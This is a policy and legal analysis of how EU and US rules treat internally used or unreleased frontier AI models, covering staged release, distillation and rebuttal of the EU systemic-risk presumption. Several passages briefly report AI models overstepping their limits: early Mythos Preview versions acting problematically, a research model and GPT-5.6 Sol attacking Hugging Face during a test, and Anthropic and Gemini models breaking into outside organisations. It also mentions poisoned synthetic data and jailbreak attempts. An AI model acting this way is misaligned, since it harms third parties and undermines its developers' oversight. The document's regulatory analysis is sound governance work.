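The argument of the company with the 3 × 10^25 model depends on there being no outside access, which stops being true when the first partner starts using the model for its own work. A model can still be called "unreleased" long after that, in the everyday sense of "not available to the public". That description was still defensible when Anthropic chose each of its 50 partners, but once any qualified organisation can apply and pay, as with Mythos 5.2, "restricted product" is a better description.

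More partners also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting in somebody unauthorised, and that the partners' chances are independent. For n partners, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − 0.99^n

The chance is about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200, and it passes 50% at the 69th partner. If each partner's chance were 0.1%, it would take 693 partners to pass 50%. A cap on the number of partners would therefore do little to limit the risk without some standard for their security. The April case, which involved a contractor, shows that the standard also has to cover the partners' and developer's suppliers.

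A developer's plan to withhold one named model is a poor guide to how soon the public will get a model of similar strength. Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it didn't. But nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it publicly released Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

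Classifiers keep the public from using the full abilities of Mythos 5. They are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and route them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and at launch they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the classifiers, and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. A regulator who classified models by product name would treat Mythos 5 as restricted and Fable 5 as public, and might then ask for two different sets of security measures for the same weights.

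OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in steps, so a single release date would not describe either company's launch well. Members of its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

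### Distillation and Llama 4 Behemoth

A company can also profit from a model that no outsider ever uses by distilling it, which means training a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of the larger one (the teacher). Rivals distil public models in the same way.

Besides the teacher's written answers, the student can learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", an ordinary training text supplies one continuation, Canberra. A teacher might assign 90% to Canberra, 6% to Sydney and almost nothing to "banana", so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. The training program adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

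−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Meta did this with Llama 4 Behemoth, which it announced in April 2025 as the teacher for two smaller models, Scout and Maverick. Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active for each token, according to the technical guide *Llama 4*. The 6 × P × D approximation counts only active parameters. With 30 trillion training tokens, it gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold and consistent with the estimate of 5 × 10^25 in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*. Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion tokens, comes to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold.

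Meta published the weights of Scout and Maverick but never those of Behemoth, which it reportedly abandoned because of poor performance. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of public information, lists Behemoth only as a previewed teacher model. Meta kept its largest model internal, as the company with the 3 × 10^25 model promises to do, but anyone could download the models Behemoth had helped train, and Meta can't recall those copies.

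Under the European counting rules, Behemoth's own training compute doesn't count towards a student's total, but the compute for generating private synthetic data does. At two operations per active parameter, Behemoth needs about 5.8 × 10^11 operations to process one token. If the Commission counted that processing, a student like Maverick would cross the threshold only if it learned from a finished Behemoth's outputs on at least about 13.5 trillion of its own 22 trillion training tokens, regardless of how capable Behemoth was.

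Distillation passes on whatever shows in the teacher's outputs, which can include errors and biases as well as skills, though usually in weaker form because the student is smaller. Delaney and colleagues warn that a misbehaving model or a malicious employee could poison the synthetic data used to train later models, and that this may be hard to detect. Safeguards pass on less reliably, because filters that run alongside the teacher are not part of its outputs, and a student trained only on the teacher's solutions to coding problems sees no refusals to copy. Developers therefore have good reason to add safeguards again for the student.

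Developers need to test the student separately, since it may not have the teacher's strengths or its restraint. Good results for the student also wouldn't show that the teacher is safe to use inside the company.

One of the interviewed researchers expects it to become normal for companies to train a large base model, decline to sell it because it costs too much to run and rivals could copy it, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. The large model, which is the one above the threshold, would then never be released.

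### When the duties should begin

METR objects to late testing because staff may already have used a model for months. The same objection applies to legal duties that begin only at release. For example, the law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before putting a model on the EU market. If Mythos Preview had gone on sale there on 7 April, the deadline would have been 24 March, four weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. The code also calls for assessments earlier in a model's life, though how far EU law applies to a model like Mythos Preview before any sale is a separate question.

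During those first weeks, early internal versions of Mythos Preview took a few actions that Anthropic found problematic, and internal use exposed flaws in the company's safety processes. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't know how much risk those versions posed when it first let staff use them. It had reviewed the model for 24 hours beforehand, its first such review before internal use, so an early check doesn't guarantee that a developer will understand the risk. Still, a rule that began at release would not have required that review.

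Earlier checks are practical, because developers already do them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The pilot was voluntary, so a company with something to hide might not have joined. Security has to be in place even earlier, because a thief can take a partly trained model. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

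The main objection to requiring checks from training onward is the cost of checking models that never ship. Suppose a developer trains ten models above the threshold, launches six, shelves three and keeps one for its own research. If the checks cost €2 million per model, a rule that starts at release costs €12 million and a rule that starts in training costs €20 million. Of the extra €8 million, €6 million goes on the three shelved models, which may pose little danger beyond theft. The other €2 million goes on the internal model, which the developer might use for years and a release-based rule would never cover. These figures are invented and leave out repeat tests. Anthropic, for example, tests several versions of each model because a model's abilities change during training.

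Starting some duties only when staff begin using a model for real work could avoid much of the waste. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Behemoth might still have needed a report if Meta's engineers used it for more than teaching other models, but a model that went straight from training to storage would need only protection against theft.

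### Restarting the rules at release

A defender of lighter treatment could reply that the regulator can exempt the model while it stays internal and apply the full rules if the company decides to launch it, as long as the company has to give notice of the change. This is a good answer for public misuse, because the public can't misuse a model before it has access. But the notice must leave enough time to test the model and fix any problems the tests find.

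The reply covers only the part of the risk that begins with the launch. In the earlier invented example, later release accounted for €8 million of the €28 million in expected harm from the unreleased chatbot, Model A, and €1 million of the €91 million from the research agent, Model B. Even a perfect restart could therefore remove at most 29% of the remaining harm in the first case and 1% in the second. It would come too late to prevent theft of the weights before launch, break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, or research that had already produced a successor.

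A restart also needs a trigger, and neither stepwise release nor distillation has an obvious one. In a stepwise release, lawmakers would have to choose whether the trigger is access by the first partner, the fiftieth partner or the first member of the public. With distillation, the teacher is never released, and the student may be too small to count.

Internal use also continues after a launch. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that most concerns about internal use apply whether or not the public can use the same model. Tests of the public version would miss any copies with fewer restrictions that staff still use.

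Tying duties to release could lengthen the time a model is exempt, since a company can postpone the duties by postponing the launch. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such delays widen the gap between internal and public models. Patel would instead give companies a reason to release sooner. Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one, and Patel wants the model to be in public use throughout that period. On this view, a company should not use a model to build its successor if the model is too dangerous to release.

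Patel's rule would give outsiders a chance to find faults before the company relied on the model for research. But Patel also claims that a company must make a model safe for the public, and solve other problems too, before trusting it with that research. This is doubtful, because a research model has to behave well with wide permissions and little supervision, but it doesn't have to withstand millions of strangers, some of them intent on misuse, as a public model does. A company could have excellent control over a few dozen researchers and their agents and still be unable to stop a determined stranger from getting help with a biological weapon. Forcing that company to release the model first would add public misuse, the one kind of harm that keeping it unreleased reliably prevents.

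## Whether current laws reach unreleased models

The company with the 3 × 10^25 model might not need to argue that its model is contained. If the EU AI Act doesn't apply to a model that only its developer uses, the company has no presumption of high-impact capabilities to rebut.

Unlike a provider that seeks a rebuttal under Article 52(2), a company that believes the Act doesn't cover its model decides this for itself and files nothing. The Commission may therefore never learn that the model exists.

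Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The view that such models are out of scope has support in the Act's definitions.

### Models, systems and the EU market

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The trained weights are a model. When a developer adds an interface, tools and other software, the result is a system.

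Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, which means supplying the model for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that builds a model and keeps it has not, in the ordinary sense, supplied it to anyone.

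The definition of "provider" has the same effect, because it also requires placing a model on the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, combines these definitions and concludes that the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents apply only if someone has placed it on the market.

Article 3(63) seems to strengthen this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. The word "before" is ambiguous for a model that will never reach the market. It could mean any time when the model is not on the market, in which case the exclusion might last forever. It could also mean a stage leading up to a launch, which a model with no planned launch never enters. Either way, the exclusion does not cover a model that a company uses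 to moderate users' posts, because that is not research, development or prototyping.

Article 2 contains two more exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research and development. A model that researchers deliberately give a backdoor in order to study it fits this description. A general-purpose model that a company uses for mathematics probably doesn't, because the company didn't build it only for that.

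Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before anyone markets it or puts it into service. This protects a developer still training its next flagship model. The exemption ends once the developer puts a system into service, which may happen inside the company long before a launch.

### Recital 97

The Act's recitals explain its articles, and Recital 97 directly addresses internal use. It first provides that a company's own model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own AI system and markets that system or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes a company's own use, so an internal coding agent could bring its underlying model within the Act.

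The recital then narrows this considerably. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, says the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

The next sentence limits the exemption again, since models that pose systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before July 2025, treats this as a further condition, so models with systemic risk cannot use the exemption for internal processes. On that reading, the exemption could help a bank with a modest in-house chatbot but not the company with the 3 × 10^25 model.

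The company could reply that its unreleased model is not a general-purpose model under the Act and so cannot have systemic risk. The recital repeats that the definition excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The company could also argue from the word "relevant" that a model nobody has marketed has no relevant obligations. This reply is plausible for a prototype but weak for a model that staff rely on every day, because the exclusion applies only if research, development or prototyping is the model's sole purpose.

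### The Commission's reading

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, some internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. Eight of the guidelines' nine examples involve supplying the model to others, for instance through an interface or an app. In the last, in paragraph 53, a company uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

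Much depends on the word "essential", which the Commission doesn't define. If a social network can't operate without an internal model that removes illegal posts, the model is essential to its service and also affects users' rights. Meta's test-writing tool improved Instagram's code, but Instagram would have worked without it. A research agent that designs an AI company's next model is harder to classify, because it may be essential to a future product but not to any current one. As AI takes over more of a company's programming, the company will find it harder to argue that it could provide its products without the model.

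Paragraph 53 doesn't repeat the earlier condition that the exemption is unavailable to models with systemic risk. The Commission may have changed its mind, or it may only have seen no need to restate the recital in a list of examples. Its more recent General FAQ repeats the test from paragraph 53 and also omits the condition.

In paragraphs 22 to 24, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, which also brings internal work within reach of the Act. Some duties still apply only to models placed on the market, such as publishing a summary of the training data. But providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout the lifecycle, so once the Act covers a model, it also covers the months when the model is used internally.

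Paragraph 31 explains why a notice can be due before training ends. The model is not yet on the market at that stage, so the duty must depend on what the developer plans. The earlier questions and answers make this explicit by describing duties that apply during development to models "intended for" the market.

Suppose the company estimates its compute on 1 March. If it plans to sell the model, it must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it plans to keep the model internal but changes its mind the following 15 January, it could argue that it had nothing to notify until then, and file by 29 January. The Commission would hear of the same model more than ten months later because of an intention it couldn't check. The Commission might answer that the company should have notified it at the start. The guidelines do provide for fines when a provider fails to notify, but the company would reply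 that it wasn't yet a provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. The guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission promised to update them as needed, but its page for them lists only the version of 18 July 2025.

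### The case that most internal deployment is covered

Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, goes further than the Commission. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* calls the question open but concludes that the Act covers most internal deployment. The main argument has four steps.

1. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs tools, data and permissions, which make it part of an AI system.
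2. When the company makes that system available to its own staff in the EU, it puts the system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a company's own model counts as placed on the market once it is part of such a system.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to it.

Kwon and Casper, who draw on Pistillo's work, also expect this route to cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies.

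The argument fits what is known about internal models. Those that pose the most danger inside a company tend to have many permissions, and permissions turn a model into a system. A model in storage has no permissions, so it stays outside the Act.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would oddly apply the Act to an in-house system built on a narrow, weak model but not to one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model. Legislators who wrote special rules for systemic risk are unlikely to have wanted that.

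The second step depends on where the system is used. A developer could restrict an internal system to its American offices, and Pistillo acknowledges that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". Two other provisions might still bring such a system under the Act. Article 2(1)(b) applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and Article 2(1)(c) applies to organisations outside the EU if the output of their systems is used in the EU. If a research agent in California produced results that colleagues in a European office then used, the Act might cover the agent. But both provisions mention only systems, so applying the duties for models would still require Recital 97.

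The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on Recital 97. Pistillo rejects a broad exemption for scientific research suggested by Recital 109 because a recital can't override the articles. The same objection could be made to using Recital 97, since Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention putting models into service. Pistillo would presumably answer that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means without contradicting the articles, which EU case law allows. That answer is reasonable, but Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes, in a sentence Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. For a model above the threshold, the argument therefore also needs the recital's sentence about systemic risk.

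Pistillo also considers an argument that doesn't rely on the recital. EU rules in another field count use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, so "placing on the market" might cover a developer's own use of its model. Pistillo concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between marketing a product and putting it into service. The reading also conflicts with the own-use rule in the Commission's Blue Guide, which the banks in AFME rely on.

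A developer could instead claim the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products, and would treat a better training method for commercial models as product research. The line isn't always clear, since a new learning method might begin as pure science and end up in the company's next product. Neither large scale nor private funding rules out scientific research. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and EU data protection law counts privately funded work as scientific research. But a company that uses one general-purpose model to write code, run experiments and draft contracts can't claim that science is the model's sole purpose.

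On balance, Pistillo's reading seems better for a powerful model that staff in the EU use every day, while the literal reading is better for a model that a company is still training or testing.

### Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face model

The table applies the readings to five cases. None of the results comes from a court or a Commission decision.

| Case | Only supply to others counts | Commission's guidelines | Pistillo's reading |
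|---|---|---|---|
| Model in storage, with no plan to sell it | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Model organism built for one safety experiment | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |
| Coding agent used by staff in the EU | Outside | Covered if essential to a product or service | Covered |
| Mythos Preview before its partners had access | Outside at the time | Covered if Anthropic intended to supply it in the EU | Covered if staff in the EU used it |
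| OpenAI's research model in July 2026 | Outside | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the first partners received it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic never made the model generally available, but the Act requires neither general availability nor a minimum number of customers for a model to count as placed on the market. The Commission counts access through an interface or a cloud service. If Anthropic supplied the model commercially to a single organisation in the EU, it placed the model on the market, even while describing it as unreleased.

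How much the dispute matters depends on the date of that first supply. If one of the April partners used the model in the EU, the readings differ only over the six weeks of internal use. If the first EU customer was among the organisations Anthropic invited on 2 June, they differ over 14 weeks. Those weeks include the period when early versions took actions Anthropic found problematic. The Commission could still argue that the duties applied from training onward, since Anthropic was preparing the model for customers.

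OpenAI's research model is a harder case because OpenAI never meant to sell it. The Next Web takes the literal view that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did. Pistillo's reading doesn't clearly lead to a different answer, because the break-in happened during a test and Article 2(8) excludes testing before a system goes into service. If OpenAI's researchers were already using the model for their work, the exclusion may no longer apply, but somebody would still have to show a link to the EU.

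Under the lifecycle rule, if OpenAI developed the research model from the same pre-training run as a model it sells in the EU, the Commission would regard them as one model, and the Act would apply. OpenAI has said that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but similar scale doesn't show whether they came from the same run. A regulator would need the training records to find out.

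GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, took part in the attack. The copies in the test had weaker safeguards than the product, but they were still the same model under the lifecycle rule. The Commission could therefore examine much of the incident without deciding whether the Act covers the research model.

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU authorities. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) questions whether the Act required the report. If it didn't, the Commission learned of the incident partly because OpenAI chose to cooperate, and another developer might choose not to report.

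### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office has begun asking about these incidents while the legal dispute continues. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. According to 虎嗅网, the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies.

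The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), linked the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google had disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

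The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in November. Uuk lists the questions, which include how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that some lawyers dispute whether the Act applies in these cases. The requests don't settle the matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and so are providers whatever the status of their internal models. A developer with nothing on sale, as Safe Superintelligence might be for years, would be a much clearer test.

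The AI Office could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though the decision may slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Opening proceedings would be a change of approach for the AI Office, which until August relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. It planned to use its formal powers when those discussions fell short, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

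Even if the Act covers an internal model, the Commission may learn little about it. Kwon and Casper point out that companies following the EU's code of practice must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents, so it would not learn about the model's abilities before an incident occurred.

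### California and New York

American state legislators have dealt with internal use more directly. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. New York's legislators amended their RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but it does not apply until 1 January 2027.

Both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it only uses internally. But both laws require a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state a confidential summary of its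 assessments of internal use every quarter.

Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", so a developer can't tell whether the test is the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Five researchers running a model on 10,000 chips might count as extensive use by one measure but not by another. The requirement to submit quarterly summaries doesn't depend on the word, but the summaries contain the company's conclusions without the test data behind them, and neither state has an independent way to check them.

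California's and New York's laws differ in how officials learn about developers and incidents. New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no register, but its law protects employees who report dangers, which New York's does not. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

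Both laws apply their internal-use duties only to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small companies, but it could also exempt a developer that spends billions of investors' money on training, if it has little revenue because it keeps all its models internal.

### The federal bill and the compute gap

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, is still a bill, so it imposes no duties. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than either state receives. Developers of advanced systems would have to cooperate whether or not they had released anything.

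However, the bill enforces its rules mainly by banning the deployment of systems that don't comply, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the duty to cooperate, without officials noticing. The department would have to know the model existed before it could ask for the weights.

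| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Internal use | Disputed | Express duties for large developers | Express duties for large developers | Duty to cooperate, with no effective penalty |
| Regular information on internal models | None specific to a model | Quarterly summaries | Quarterly summaries and a register of developers | None unless requested |
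| Status in December 2026 | Commission enforcing since August | In force | Starts in January 2027 | Proposed |

The American rules are clearer about internal use, but their threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high. The company's model, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, falls below that threshold whether or not the company releases the model. Some models that advanced the frontier also fall below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train.

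A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and used only in-house could therefore fall outside all four sets of rules. Its training compute would be below the American thresholds, and its developer could argue that it was never on the EU market. If European courts accepted that argument, the developer would not have to tell any regulator that the model exists.

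## Whether containment should rebut the presumption of systemic risk

If the company with the 3 × 10^25 model loses the dispute over scope, or decides not to risk one, it has to notify the Commission. It can then avoid the extra duties only by rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. Article 52(2), in the European Commission's text, lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The company would like containment to count as one of those characteristics.

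### What a provider has to show

A provider presents its arguments with its notice, so it may have to make them before it has finished training the model. It also bears the burden of producing evidence. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, so raising some doubt is unlikely to be enough.

The presumption is that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches the most advanced models, so a provider rebuts it mainly by showing that the model doesn't. The Commission could still designate the model on other grounds, such as its reach. The Commission wants benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, how they selected the training data, which tools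 they expect the model to use, and how much text it can handle at once. The Commission's examples don't include release plans.

The standard rises as the best models improve. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold, so a developer at three times the threshold has a harder case to make than one at 1.1 times. But a large training run can produce a disappointing model, as Meta reportedly found with Llama 4 Behemoth. A developer in that position could have a good argument against the presumption if its model's benchmark results were far enough behind those of the best models.

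The law firm DLA Piper points out that the proof can be difficult, because a provider may have to show that emergent properties, which appear in a model without anyone having planned them, have not appeared and will not. Keeping a model internal makes this harder because few people have been able to explore it. Legislators noted in Recital 111 that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

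Article 52(2) also seems to allow for a model that has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. In paragraph 33 of the guidelines, the Commission accepts that such cases may exist but gives no example. A containment argument would have to rely on this possibility, since containing a model doesn't make it less capable.

In paragraph 40, the Commission largely rules out arguments of this kind. It considers mitigations, whether in place or planned, "not suitable grounds" for taking a model out of the class. It reasons that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate. The provider can use the mitigations to help meet its duties under Article 55, but they don't remove those duties.

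### What happens after the decision

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear the provider's response and give the provider access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

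Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the company's duties. If its training run crosses 10^25 FLOP on 1 June and the Commission decides on 1 October, the company must comply throughout those four months, whatever the outcome. Although Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, the company cannot delay compliance by filing a weak rebuttal.

No decision on a rebuttal appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, and the CADE Project reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list would omit both models whose rebuttals were accepted and models that nobody had notified, so it would not reveal which rebuttals had succeeded.

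The latest procedural rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), cover model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines, but do not set out how officials should decide a rebuttal. For now, the meaning of "specific characteristics" depends on the wording of the Act and on guidelines that a court could overrule.

### The company's argument

To win under Article 52(2), the company needs three premises.

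1. A model with high-impact capabilities may still present no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
2. Containment is one of those characteristics.
3. A contained model presents no systemic risk.

The article's wording supports the first premise. The third is false if "contained" means only "unreleased", since a thief can take the weights and an agent can break out during a test. It is much more plausible if the model is contained in the full sense, though the company could still cause harm with what it learns from the model.

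The company would also have to prove all this for each of the systemic risks that providers must address. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control, cyber offence, chemical and biological incidents, and harmful manipulation among them. Evidence that no customer can misuse the model does little to rule out loss of control, which can happen without any customers.

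A company with an exceptionally well-guarded model might prove the third premise, but its rebuttal would still fail if containment isn't a characteristic of the model.

### Characteristics and custody

Containment depends on how the company looks after the model, and it is lost if someone copies the weights and runs them on a computer elsewhere. The copy could write the same code and find the same software flaws as the original, but it would no longer be behind the company's firewall, and its new owner could sell access to it.

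The AI Act contains no copy test, but the test is a simple way to separate a model's characteristics from how it is kept. It needs one refinement because some safeguards also survive copying. Refusal training changes the weights, so a copy would refuse harmful requests too, at least until its owner retrained it, but it would still have the underlying abilities. A feature that supports a rebuttal should therefore both stay with a copy and limit what the model is capable of.

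| Feature | Would a perfect copy keep it? | Does it limit the model's capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| No virology in the training data | Yes | Probably, until someone adds the missing material |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes | No |
| A filter on the model's answers | No | No |
| An isolated computer | No | No, though it limits what the model can reach |
| A decision not to release the model | No | No |

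Leaving virology out of the training data would not by itself rebut the presumption, since the model might match the best models in other dangerous fields. But it is the right kind of evidence, which is why the Commission asks providers how they selected their data.

Declining to sell a model seems to count as a mitigation, which paragraph 40 excludes. The Commission's General FAQ gives limiting who may use a model as an example of mitigation, and excluding everyone outside the company is a strict form of that limit. The company could object that it has simply done nothing. But to show that the containment is secure and lasting, it would have to describe guards, network controls and monitoring, all of which are measures it takes to reduce risk.

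The company has a better reply in Annex XIII of the Act, which lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model as having systemic risk. The list, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, includes the number of parameters, the training data and the results of capability tests, but also the tools that the model has access to. A developer can add or remove tools without changing the weights, so legislators didn't confine classification to features that a copy of the weights would keep.

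That weakens the copy test as a reading of the whole Act, but it barely helps the company. The Annex mentions tools together with benchmarks, autonomy and scalability, which suggests that legislators saw them as evidence of what a model can do in practice. If a model can do dangerous work once someone connects it to the internet, cutting the connection doesn't show that it lacks the ability, and the developer could restore the connection in minutes.

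The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, also supports this reading. It explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The briefing can't settle a legal dispute, and the definition of systemic risk does mention effects as well as capabilities. But if legislators had wanted to classify models by their circumstances, they would probably have relied less on training compute, which doesn't change with circumstances.

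The word "exceptionally" is an even greater obstacle for the company. A provider must often file its notice before training begins, when there is no model for outsiders to use. If having no outside users were enough, every provider filing at that stage could make the same argument, and the exception would no longer be exceptional. The company would have to rely instead on its plan to keep the model internal, which is even less a characteristic of the weights than a firewall is.

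### Whether low reach should help the provider

The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable harm, which weakens any argument the company might base on the word "reach". The definition ends by referring to risks that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", so a regulator has to consider how a risk could spread as well as how far it has already spread. A model with no business customers today may have many after a theft or a change of plan.

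Annex XIII seems to offer more, because two of its seven criteria are about users: reach, which is presumed at 10,000 business users, and the number of registered end-users. A provider might reasonably ask why having many users can bring a model into the class if having none can't take it out.

Under Recital 111 of the Act, a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact through its reach. A moderately capable model with millions of users can therefore qualify, and so can a highly capable model with no users. Low reach helps a provider rebut the presumption only if its model also lacks high-impact capabilities, which is already a good rebuttal.

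There is a sensible policy behind the "or". Suppose a model's expected harm in a year is

R = u × d + q × D

where u is the number of users, d the average harm per user, q the chance of a severe event that needs few users or none, and D the damage from that event. With invented figures, ten million users at €2 each contribute €20 million, and a 0.1% chance of €50 billion in damage contributes another €50 million. Cutting the number of users to zero lowers the total from €70 million to €50 million. More reach adds to the harm, but having no reach leaves the severe event untouched. The sum is more favourable to the company if users also raise q, since each one is a possible attacker, but q doesn't fall to zero while staff and thieves can still use the model.

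Reduced reach can help a provider in one situation, when the Commission has designated its model under Annex XIII. Article 52(5) then allows the provider to ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new and detailed reasons. Suppose the Commission designated a fairly weak model because 15,000 European businesses used it, and the provider then withdrew it from sale. The withdrawal would undercut the reason for the designation, so the provider ought to have a strong case.

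Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider whose model is in the class because of its compute. This is reasonable for arguments about users, because the presumption was never based on them, but less reasonable for an old model. A model that matched the best in 2026 may be far behind by 2029, yet under Article 52 its provider presents its arguments with the original notice. An express right to submit new capability evidence would help developers with old models in storage, without requiring the Commission to rely on their containment measures.

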